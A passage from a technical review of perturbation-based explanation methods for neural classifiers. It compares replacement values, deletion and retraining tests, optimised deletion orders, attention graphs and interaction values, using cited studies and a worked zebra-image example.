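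Picard and colleagues try to prove a general result of this kind, that gradients give the best order for removing features when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise raises the features on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first gives the highest sum of outputs, which is the worst result. Gradients would give the best order if the noise lowered the features on average. Their conclusion that the best order depends on the replacement still holds.

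These results don't contradict the claim about large patches, because Picard and colleagues removed individual pixels and never varied the patch size. Wang and Wang also found that the reference value strongly affected pixel-by-pixel tests of gradients and integrated gradients. But in their reasoning about large patches, they assume that a replacement can go wrong only by leaving information behind or by looking strange, when it can also be evidence for or against the class.

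### When the replacement looks like water

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually appears dark. They trained and tested it on about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods. To score a patch, they replaced it and measured how much the probability of water fell on average across the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A positive score therefore means the patch supported the prediction.

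They compared five replacements, using patches of 32 by 32 pixels:

- the darkest value in the image;
- the average value of the image's dry land;
- a single value drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the patch's surroundings;
- a patch from another image;
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

With the darkest value, dry land generally scored higher than water. A very dark patch on dry land resembles water, so it adds evidence for water as well as removing evidence for land. The next three replacements produced maps similar to one another, probably because most of the randomly drawn values and patches came from dry land. Shuffling the pixels mainly highlighted shorelines, where it mixes water with land.

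In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, the dry-land average gave water positive scores and land negative ones. Shuffling reversed both signs, even though the network and the images were the same. A reader would have drawn opposite conclusions about which areas supported the prediction, depending on which method was used.

Schlegel and Hänsch then tested the maps on 44 images by removing the highest-scored patches first and measuring how much the predicted water still overlapped the real water, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. With maps based on the dry-land average, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals for two of the five groups of images. For the other three groups, it fell only slightly until the water patches were removed. Maps based on the darkest value did poorly in every group, and no replacement was best overall.

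Even this test required choosing a replacement. When the researchers used random noise, the network classified the altered areas as water, whether they had originally shown land or water. The researchers therefore replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value.

The patches were 32 pixels wide, the same as the largest ones in Wang and Wang's experiment, so that width does not make the choice of reference value unimportant in general. But each patch covered only 1/256 of the image, compared with 1/49 in the other study, and Schlegel and Hänsch compared the replacements at only one size, so it is unclear whether the differences would shrink for larger patches. They did vary the patch size from 8 to 128 pixels when using the dry-land average. Large patches often covered both river and land, so the score could not distinguish their effects. Larger patches may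 make the reference value less important, but they also make the explanation less precise.

### Retraining, and replacements that are hard to detect

Training a network on masked inputs can make them less strange to it. Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the top-ranked pixels are probably the ones that carry the information. ROAR takes a lot of computation because each share of removed pixels requires another network. Wang and Wang also object that it explains the dataset and the type of network more than the particular network under study.

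Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another problem: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation removes the object, but the new network can infer the answer from the position of the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation looks bad. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a network that received only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

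Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps hard to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. ROAD does not retrain the network.

Rong and colleagues used these replacements to rank eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings had a correlation of 0.01 when a fixed colour replaced the pixels, and 0.58 with ROAD. ROAD's rankings closely matched those from retraining with the same replacement, with correlations of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

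ROAD saves a lot of computation, but agreement between two tests does not show that either is right. The eight methods were also all variants of two gradient-based techniques. ROAD fills a gap with the surrounding colours, so some information can remain, as it does with blurring.

### Training the network on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the network that people will use to handle masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but is missing a random 50% to 95% of its tokens (words or parts of words). This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On masked texts from one dataset, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

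The additional training also changed the explanations. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best search found small sets of words that preserved an ordinary network's full confidence in its original prediction. For networks with the additional training, the best sets lost about 14 points of confidence. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to strange inputs, for which it is easier to find sets of words that push the confidence to 0 or 1.

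They acknowledge that this remedy may not entirely remove the influence of the random seed, but it is convincing for someone who is still developing a network. It does not help an outside auditor who must explain a finished network, since further training would change it.

For language models that are already trained, Hase and colleagues recommend using the mask token or preventing the network from attending to the removed words. These two methods lowered accuracy the least when random words were removed. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model often lowered accuracy by over ten points more. Hase and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the input is more unusual, but a plausible new word could also lower accuracy by changing the correct answer.

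### Changing inputs without removing parts

*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) is designed to preserve the overall shape of the data. Real inputs usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, like a thin sheet in a room. EMaP estimates the direction of the sheet near several inputs, including the one it explains. It then adds random noise and subtracts the part that runs along the sheet, so the inputs move only at right angles to it.

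They prove that, for small changes, moving data points at right angles to the sheet distorts the distances between them less in the worst case than moving them along it. Suppose two points are 10 units apart. If each moves one unit towards the other along the sheet, they end up 8 units apart. If each instead moves one unit at right angles to the sheet, in opposite directions, they end up about 10.2 units apart.

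Vu and colleagues report that EMaP improves explanations and helps against a known attack, in which a biased model detects perturbed inputs and passes them to a harmless model. But EMaP needs a sample of training data and a learned map of its structure. The altered inputs also leave the data manifold, so individual inputs can be unrealistic even though EMaP preserves the overall shape of the data. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* instead uses a generative model to keep a gradient method's intermediate images closer to real ones.

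Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, change every pixel by only one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that should lower the class probability according to the gradient. They then undo the changes, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and measure how quickly the probability recovers. A random ranking should come last in any sensible test. With their test it came last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, but when pixels were deleted by turning them black, it came last in only two.

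The test needs gradients, so it is not model-agnostic. It also favours gradient methods, because the effect of such a small change to a pixel is roughly proportional to the size of that pixel's gradient. Ranking pixels by gradient size therefore comes close to the best possible result, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients took the top two places on all three datasets. Neither this test nor EMaP can show what the network would do if the zebra's head were absent, because both alter the image without removing the head.

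### Choosing a replacement for a given use

No experiment can establish one replacement that is correct for every purpose, because people mean different things when they say that part of an input is absent. For a particular use, investigators can settle much of the disagreement by stating what would be there instead. A doctor who suspects that a network relies on a watermark should compare the X-ray with the same X-ray without the watermark. Someone who wants to know how a flood map would change if a certain field were dry should replace the field with dry ground from a similar scene.

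If there is no obvious alternative, the investigator can still check for the main problems. Replacing the whole image shows whether the replacement itself contains evidence for the class. In the zebra example, the model still outputs 0.4 for the fully blurred image. Replacing random areas of the same size as the explanation's region shows how much of the fall in output comes from damaging any area of that size. These checks take only a few extra queries.

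Repeating the explanation with a second reasonable replacement is also worthwhile because it shows which findings depend on that choice, though it usually doubles the number of queries. In the zebra example, one striped patch keeps the output at 0.8 whether the other three patches are black or blurred, but the stripes rank above the head by Shapley value only when the replacement is black.

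## Whether the best order explains the model or exploits it

A search that maximises the score on a deletion test will return an order with a high score. That score shows that the search worked, but not that the order explains the network.

Wang and Wang argue that the best order should count as the explanation anyway. Researchers judge explanations by deletion tests because they regard a part as important if deleting it changes the output. They had no way to find the best order, so they used other methods and measured how close these came. If this is what importance means, methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE only approximate the explanation that the best order gives.

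They also call the usual practice circular, because researchers use the test to rank explanation methods and then judge the test by how it ranks those same methods. The verdict therefore depends on which methods the researchers choose. The reference value seems very important when they test integrated gradients, but much less so when they test Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. The best order depends only on the network and the test, so it shows what scores well on the test without relying on any other method.

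Hase and colleagues provide some support for searching directly. Of the methods they compared for finding important words, only their own local search consistently did better than a random search.

But every method is the best possible on some test. Zhou and Shah point out that if explanations were scored by how close they come to LIME's, LIME would get a perfect score. The case for the best order therefore depends on independent reasons to trust the deletion test. Wang and Wang ask of any such optimum, "is that the desired explanation?", and leave the question open.

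The main worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah describe two ways this could happen. The explanation could do well on one test but badly on closely related ones, or the search could find odd inputs that fool the network, as an adversarial attack does.

### Testing each order on the opposite test

Wang and Wang tested orders optimised for MoRF with LeRF, and orders optimised for LeRF with MoRF. The MoRF-optimised orders did very badly, because the output fell quickly when their lowest-ranked patches, which should have been unimportant, were deleted first. The LeRF-optimised orders did well, because deleting their top-ranked patches first lowered the output quickly.

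Wang and Wang attribute the difference to out-of-distribution inputs. MoRF gives a good result whenever a few deletions lower the output, whatever the reason. A few black squares in the places that most confuse the network can lower it just as effectively as removing the object. LeRF gives a good result when the output stays high, and strange inputs usually lower it, so a LeRF search tends to avoid them. For a photograph of a crane, the MoRF order looked noisier as the patches got smaller, and it deleted meaningful parts only with 16 patches. They therefore recommend LeRF − MoRF first, LeRF alone second, and MoRF alone only with great care.

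The result fits this account but could have other causes. The four-patch example contains no strange inputs, yet each of the two best orders misses the best sum on the opposite test by 0.4 because the stripes are redundant. MoRF also barely constrains the bottom of the ranking. If the output is close to zero after ten of 49 deletions, the other 39 patches can follow in almost any order without changing the sum. Some patches that show the object may end up at the bottom, where LeRF deletes them first.

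### Checks on a searched explanation

Zhou and Shah tested their beam-search explanations of a film-review classifier on four measures that the search had not optimised. The table shows three of them. Higher values are better in the first and third columns, and lower values are better in the second.

| Explanation | Predictions that change without the top word | Share of words removed before the prediction changes | Rank correlation with single-word effects |
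|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.44 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.00 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.00 |

Occlusion necessarily ranks highest in the first and third columns, which concern single words. A random order did best on the fourth measure, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important words are added. Zhou and Shah reject this measure as flawed. The searched explanation's performance clearly did not collapse outside its own test. But these measures also work by deleting words, so they would not reveal a weakness that all deletion tests share.

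Zhou and Shah next looked for signs that the search had exploited the network. If a good score depended on a few unusual inputs, it should drop sharply when the words are deleted in a slightly different order. They added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to four places in sentences that averaged 19 words. On two measures, the explanation found by search got worse slightly faster than the others but was still the best at the highest noise level. They conclude that any exploitation is slight. However, this check would not detect a word that misleads the network in almost any context.

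In their most informative check, they gave the reviews random labels and inserted words that revealed the label, such as "terrible" or "excellent", so that a classifier could succeed only by using these words. They then measured what share of the inserted words each method ranked at the top.

| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
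| A sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| A sentence, positive label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Common words swapped, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

In the last row, for example, every article became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The search misses some of this evidence because, according to Zhou and Shah, it only deletes words and never changes "the" to "a".

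No explanation method could have optimised for this test, because none has access to which words the researchers planted. The searched explanation was about as good as LIME at finding what the classifier used, despite its clear lead on the test it was optimised for. All these results come from short film reviews, and the researchers could only plant fairly simple evidence.

### Confident predictions from meaningless inputs

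Other experiments give more reason for concern. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important words of an input as long as the network's prediction stayed the same. This procedure, which they call input reduction, closely resembles a LeRF search. Given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one network correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 0.78 confidence. When only the word "did" was left of the question, it gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

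Questions about such paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 81 out of 100 with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. When people compared a reduced question with one that had lost the same number of words at random, they preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found something similar in images. They used a greedy LeRF search on single pixels, repeatedly masking the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 50 scattered dots. One network classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs and 10% of images with a random 5% of the pixels. Four people classified the dots correctly 19% of the time. On larger photographs,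 the pixels that sufficed for the classification "traffic light" lay in the sky.

Feng and colleagues blame the network for such explanations, although a person shown these words or dots would probably think the method had failed. In one example, the question asks where the Broncos, a football team, practised, and the paragraph mentions two teams. The network treats "Broncos" as the least important word and remains just as confident without it, although nobody could then tell which team the question means. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should show them, and that one designed to match people's expectations would hide the problem. Hase and colleagues likewise stress that an explanation of this kind does not justify the decision.

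Changing the network changes the result, as this reading predicts. Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The reduced questions then kept 5.0 words on average, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52. The network's accuracy on full questions did not fall. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Further training on randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement.

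Carter and colleagues also tried to show that the dots contain real information about the classes. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and these reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Networks trained on random pixels reached only 51%. But the original network had seen each whole test image before the pixels were selected, so their positions may reveal its prediction. This is a serious possibility because Rong and colleagues found that the shape of a mask can reveal the class on this same dataset. Other networks, trained on full photographs, classified only 26% to 29% of the reduced images correctly.

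Even a correct result of this kind only describes the reduced input. The word "did" is enough to produce the answer when the paragraph is present, but this does not show that the network relied on "did" when it had the whole question, since it may have reached the same output in a different way.

### The same output by a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this possibility directly. They used gradients to find pixel masks of several sizes, each inside the next, that maximise the insertion score. To see whether the masked images produced the output in the same way as the original, they looked at the network's channels, the internal units that each respond to some visual pattern:

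1. In a late layer, they switched off the channels that mattered most for the original image, one at a time, until the probability of the class had halved.
2. They repeated the insertion test with these channels switched off.
3. They calculated what share of the insertion score was left.

A large share means the masked images reach the class mainly through other channels. The researchers also ran the search on a completely black image to see whether it could still produce a chosen class. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs.

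| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Score left without the original channels | Success on black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| Direct optimisation with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | – |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | – |

Direct optimisation has by far the best insertion score, but most of that score does not depend on the channels behind the original prediction. The search can even make the model predict the class from an image that shows nothing, so the mask's pattern can itself act as evidence. Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. This removes most of the problem, but also most of direct optimisation's lead in insertion score.

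These results weaken the advice to prefer LeRF. Both tests used black replacements, so insertion here is the same as LeRF, but the order optimised for insertion had the worst deletion score of the methods compared on this network. LeRF − MoRF would not have revealed the problem either, because direct optimisation also has the largest difference between the two scores, 0.642 compared with 0.469 for ClipGrad.

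Zhang and McMillan's result probably conflicts with Wang and Wang's because the two searches had different amounts of freedom. Wang and Wang swapped whole patches 32 pixels wide, while Zhang and McMillan adjusted single pixels, allowed partial masking and followed the network's gradients. Zhang and McMillan did not test a patch search like TRACE, so nobody knows how much of TRACE's score would remain after the same check.

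The check also has weaknesses, since switching channels off can put the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a version that masks image patches gave direct optimisation 0.453, slightly below two ordinary methods at 0.462 and 0.467. The black-image test still exposed the problem on this model, with a success rate of 99.5%.

### Deletion scores and a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and outputs the most common foreground colour, so every coloured foreground pixel matters equally and the background does not matter. They built one version that ignores colours it was not designed for and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might.

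They ranked existing explanation methods by how well their maps matched the relevant pixels, then ranked them again by insertion and deletion scores. These are the correlations between the two rankings:

| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Reacts unpredictably | 0.47 | 0.02 |

In the second version, the insertion score contained almost no information about which methods had found the right pixels, and even in the first, the agreement was only moderate. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison itself, because the match with the relevant pixels depends on the size of the attribution values, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test searched orders. But if a test ranks ordinary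 methods this poorly, a record score on it is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### Results outside the optimised test

Two 2026 studies trained networks to produce good rankings and then tried other measures. Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to black out, in ranked order, before the predicted class changed. For ResNet50, this took 17% of the image with their method and 24% with RISE. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, it took 21% and 44%. Adding noise to the image also changed their maps less than those of eight other methods.

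Randomising the weights of the network being explained produced maps that had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.05). The explainer therefore doesn't simply outline the main object whatever the network does, but it could still be exploiting the network, because a pattern that fools a network also depends on its weights.

Schinagl and colleagues expected an explainer trained on single pixels to learn to exploit the network's weaknesses, so they trained AHA on grid squares instead and penalised isolated peaks in the map. They evaluated it with ROAD, which fills the gaps with colours from the surrounding pixels. The table compares AHA with the search-based Metric-Driven Attributions and with TIS, which optimises neither test. Both columns use the same 5,000 images and classifier.

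| Method | Insertion − deletion | LeRF − MoRF with ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |

AHA's lead over TIS nearly disappears under ROAD, and Metric-Driven Attributions drops from second place to third. The two columns are not on the same scale, but the change in ranking suggests that part of the advantage from optimising a test is specific to that test. ROAD is still a deletion test, so switching to it is a fairly mild change.

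Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by what people can do with them. An explanation should make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a false cue that a network has learned, compared with no explanation or an older one. Schinagl and colleagues' sunglasses experiment came close to this, but they had planted the white circle themselves, so they knew what to look for.

A more convincing experiment would train many networks, some with hidden false cues, and give different groups of people searched orders, LIME explanations or no explanation. The researchers would count how often each group identified the faulty networks and named the cue. A search could not optimise its order for this task because it has no information about which cues were planted. The group without explanations is essential because, as Zhou and Shah note, earlier studies cast doubt on whether any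 explanations help people with such tasks.

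## Whether an order says enough

Even if the search finds the best order without exploiting any weakness in the network, the order may not give users the information they want. Wang and Wang prefer orders because they consider attribution values ambiguous, but a single order can be ambiguous too. The four-patch example shows how this can happen with the LeRF − MoRF objective they recommend.

### Tied orders

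The score depends only on where patch 4, the zebra's head, stands in the ranking. Six orders put it in each position.

| Rank of patch 4 | LeRF | MoRF | LeRF − MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Second | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Least important | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Half of the 24 orders therefore share the best score. The head is second most important in six of them and least important in the other six. Wang and Wang's annealing starts from a random order and returns a single one, so two runs on the same image could rank the head differently, and the user could not tell from either result that other orders score equally well.

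The head's two positions tie only because the stripes are worth exactly four times as much as the head. If the stripes are worth a and the head b, the score is b with the head second and a − 3b with the head last. Real networks will rarely produce that exact ratio. But swapping the stripes leaves the score unchanged whatever a and b are, and ties of this kind are common. If 30 of 49 patches show only sky and have no effect on the network's output, reordering those 30 gives about 2.7 × 10³² orders with the same score.

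### Small changes in the output

Suppose the stripes are worth 0.82 and the head 0.18. The best score is now 0.28, and the head comes last. If the stripes are worth 0.78 and the head 0.22, the best score is 0.22, and the head comes second. A shift of 0.02 either way decides whether the head comes second or last, but it changes the head's Shapley value by 0.02 and each striped patch's by less than 0.01.

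Like any ranking, the ranking by Shapley values would also reverse at some point, here when the head's value passes 0.25. But a reader can see from the values that 0.26 and 0.22 are close, while adjacent ranks are one place apart however close the values are.

Studies of rankings based on attribution values suggest how often this matters. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested which ranks hold up despite the random sampling in SHAP. At an error rate of 5%, it could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, although in the most extreme case it verified the top six. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical features into bins and compared the explanations before and after. With three bins of equal width, the SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, which reordered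 features in the middle of the ranking but never at the top. Neither result is about searched orders, which have different sources of error. Still, it is worth repeating the search from several random starts before relying on a middle rank from TRACE.

### Size and structure

A rank also gives no information about magnitude. Møller and colleagues say that their own method's values show the correct order but not how much the output falls. They add that any single map of importance assumes that the best sets of different sizes are nested, an assumption they call arguably unrealistic for many real models. Without it, each set size would need its own map.

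The order can also hide how the patches work together. Suppose a second network adds the 0.8 only if all three striped patches are visible. Each of the 24 orders has the same LeRF − MoRF score on this network as on the original, so we cannot tell from the search whether any one striped patch is enough or all three are needed.

This is true in general. The objective can be written as

LeRF − MoRF = Σ over k of [ v(top k) − v(N without top k) ]

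where "top k" is the set of the k highest-ranked parts. Now replace v with a second function, v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S). Each term becomes v(N) − v(N without top k) − v(N) + v(top k), which is what it was before. In the example, v* is the network that needs all three stripes.

Printing the outputs beside the ranking solves part of this problem. For the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3, from most to least important, LeRF deletion gives 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0 on the original network and 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 on the second. These outputs distinguish the two networks and show how much each deletion changes the output.

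However, the LeRF and MoRF curves together cover only eight of the 16 sets of patches. Along this ranking, both curves would look the same if the network ignored patch 2 completely. (The search would then prefer a different ranking, but the curves do not show that.)

Another remedy is to report several good orders, or only what they have in common. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does the latter for equally good models that give different orders for one prediction, keeping only the comparisons that hold in every order. This rule leaves no comparisons for the 12 tied orders. With weights of 0.82 and 0.18, it correctly leaves "each striped patch outranks the head". With 0.78 and 0.22, it again leaves nothing, even though every best order puts the head second, so it can discard a real finding.

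The larger patches that Wang and Wang recommend also help by making the orders less noisy. If one patch covered all the stripes, the example would have a single best order, with the stripes first and a score of 0.6. But enlarging the patches only merges neighbours, and parts that can substitute for each other may be far apart, like two copies of a fact in a long document.

### What a highlighted area guarantees

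Wang and Wang claim that, for a highlighted area, the prediction "will change as long as this area is masked" and will stay the same as long as the area is preserved. The table shows a test of this claim on two of the tied rankings.

| Highlighted area | Ranking 1, 2, 3, 4: output if masked | Output if only this area is kept | Ranking 1, 4, 2, 3: output if masked | Output if only this area is kept |
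|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top patch | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top two | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Top three | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Suppose the prediction changes when the output falls below 0.5. Keeping the highlighted area preserves the prediction in every row. Masking it changes the prediction only for the first ranking, and only if the highlight covers exactly the top three patches. For the second ranking, masking never changes the prediction, because patch 3 is still visible.

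The objective adds up results for areas of every size, so it guarantees nothing about the particular area in a heatmap. TRACE's average score on ResNet-18 was 31.69, or 0.66 for each of the 48 sizes smaller than the full 49-patch image. Still, an image with that score must have at least one size at which keeping only the area gives an output at least 0.66 higher than masking it, so the masked output is at most 0.34. The claim may therefore be true of some area in a typical photograph, but the user has to find out which.

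The user can easily check the highlighted area by masking it and running the network again. A second run, with everything else masked, tests whether the area is enough on its own.

### The waterbird demonstration

Wang and Wang also show how an order might expose a false cue. They trained two networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water or land. In one network's training data, all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. In the other's, 999 of every 1,000 birds of each kind appeared on the matching background, so the background alone was an almost perfect cue.

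Both networks correctly classified a test image of a waterbird on water with more than 99.99% confidence, so their outputs gave no reason to distrust either. But their deletion orders differed. When Wang and Wang deleted the least important patches first, the last patches left showed the bird's wings for the first network and the coastline for the second.

This example clearly illustrates what an order can reveal, but it is a single image, and the researchers knew which cue to look for. It does not show how often TRACE would find such a cue, how often it would highlight the background for a network that does not rely on it, or whether Grad-CAM or occlusion would have done as well. It also does not show that the second network ignores the bird, because the wings alone might also be enough for the prediction. Pasting the same bird onto land would directly test whether the background can change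 the prediction.

### Graphs of alternative regions

*One Explanation is Not Enough* introduced the structured attention graph, which shows several sufficient regions together. Shitole and colleagues choose three regions that each keep at least 90% of the network's confidence and overlap as little as possible. They then delete one patch at a time from each region and show the confidence that remains. They stop following a branch once the confidence falls below 40%, to keep the graph readable.

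For the four-patch image, the graph would start from patches {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, each with an output of 1.0. Deleting the head (patch 4) from any of these pairs lowers the output to 0.8, while deleting the striped patch lowers it to 0.2. A reader can see that any striped patch can substitute for another and that the stripes matter more than the head. For the network that needs all three stripes, the graph would start from only the whole image.

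Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, with two partly covered versions of each, and predicted which version the network would classify more confidently. Guessing would give five correct answers on average.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
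| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that students' accuracy rose from 57% without an explanation to 86% with the graph, while both heatmaps slightly lowered it. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was not true of the other two groups. They took longer to answer.

This is much better evidence than a deletion score, because it measures whether people can predict what the network will do. But the task suited the graph, because it used images with several sufficient regions and students could click on a covered version of an image to highlight the overlapping parts of the graph. Forty more students used versions without the clicking or without the graph structure, and both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version. No group received a deletion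 order with its output curve, so the study does not show how an order would compare.

Three starting regions may also be too few. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) searched for minimal sufficient regions in 5,000 photographs and found an average of 7 to 13 per image, depending on the network. Many of these may overlap heavily. They then counted the smaller subsets of these regions that kept at least half the confidence.

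| Network | Regions per image | Patches per region | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

A compositional network builds its confidence from many parts and loses only some of it when a few are missing. A disjunctive network needs few parts but accepts any of several combinations, as in the example with the stripes. Larger regions have more subsets, which explains some of the gap between the two versions of DeiT-S. Region size cannot explain why ResNet50 has only an eighth as many such subsets as the ordinary DeiT-S, since its regions are almost as large. A user who doesn't know the network therefore cannot assume that parts usually add up or that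 they usually replace each other.

### Interaction values

A more compact way to show how parts work together is to give a number to each pair or larger group. For parts i and j, with the parts in S already visible, the interaction is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The interaction between two parts is negative if together they add less than the sum of their separate effects, and positive if they add more. For patches 1 and 2 of the example, it is −0.8 when patch 3 is hidden and 0 when patch 3 is visible, averaging −0.4. For the network that needs all three stripes, the average is +0.4. The sign distinguishes the two networks, which have identical deletion scores, Shapley values and equal-weight LIME coefficients.

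Adding interaction terms also makes the surrogate model more accurate. With equal weights, the best linear model accounts for 50% of the variation in the example's 16 outputs. Adding terms for pairs of stripes raises this to 87.5%, and a term for all three makes the model exact.

The difficulty is the number of possible groups. An input with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few groups usually matter. It designs the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that the outputs reveal which groups matter. The method handles about 1,000 parts, and it predicted outputs for randomly masked inputs up to about 20% more accurately than scores for single parts did.

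In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified the combination of "never" and "fails", which scores for single words cannot express. For a photograph that a model described as a dog playing with a basketball, it found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between parts of the dog, which indicate redundancy, as with the zebra's stripes.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers fit trees to the model's outputs for random masks and read the interactions from the trees. On four datasets of text and captioned images, the predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model. The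 method does worse when large groups matter but their subgroups do not.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also start from trees, but compute the interactions faster and can correct for the trees' errors. Their estimates were more accurate than ProxySPEX's across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy for large groups or many parts, and they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

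These tests measure how well a method predicts outputs or estimates a defined quantity. They do not show that people understand the result, and there is reason to doubt that they do. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to retain its accuracy, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than scores for single parts. The earlier ambiguity also applies to interactions, because there are several ways to average an interaction over the other parts. Thies and colleagues' method supports up to ten definitions. A report that gives −0.4 for patches 1 and 2 therefore has to state which definition it uses, just as a report of Shapley values does.

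### Matching the form to the question

The forms of explanation answer different questions, as the example shows.

| A user's question | Form of explanation | Answer for the zebra image |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if I cover this one patch? | Occlusion value | Nothing for a striped patch, a fall of 0.2 for the head |
| How should I divide the credit for the output? | Shapley values | 0.267 for each striped patch, 0.2 for the head |
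| What is enough to keep the output at 0.8? | Sufficient region | Any one striped patch |
| In what order can I discard patches at the least cost? | LeRF deletion order with its outputs | Two striped patches, then the head, then the last striped patch |
| What else would support the output, and what if part of it were missing? | Structured attention graph | The head with any one striped patch gives 1.0, or 0.8 without the head |
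| Do these patches replace each other or need each other? | Interaction values | The stripes replace each other |

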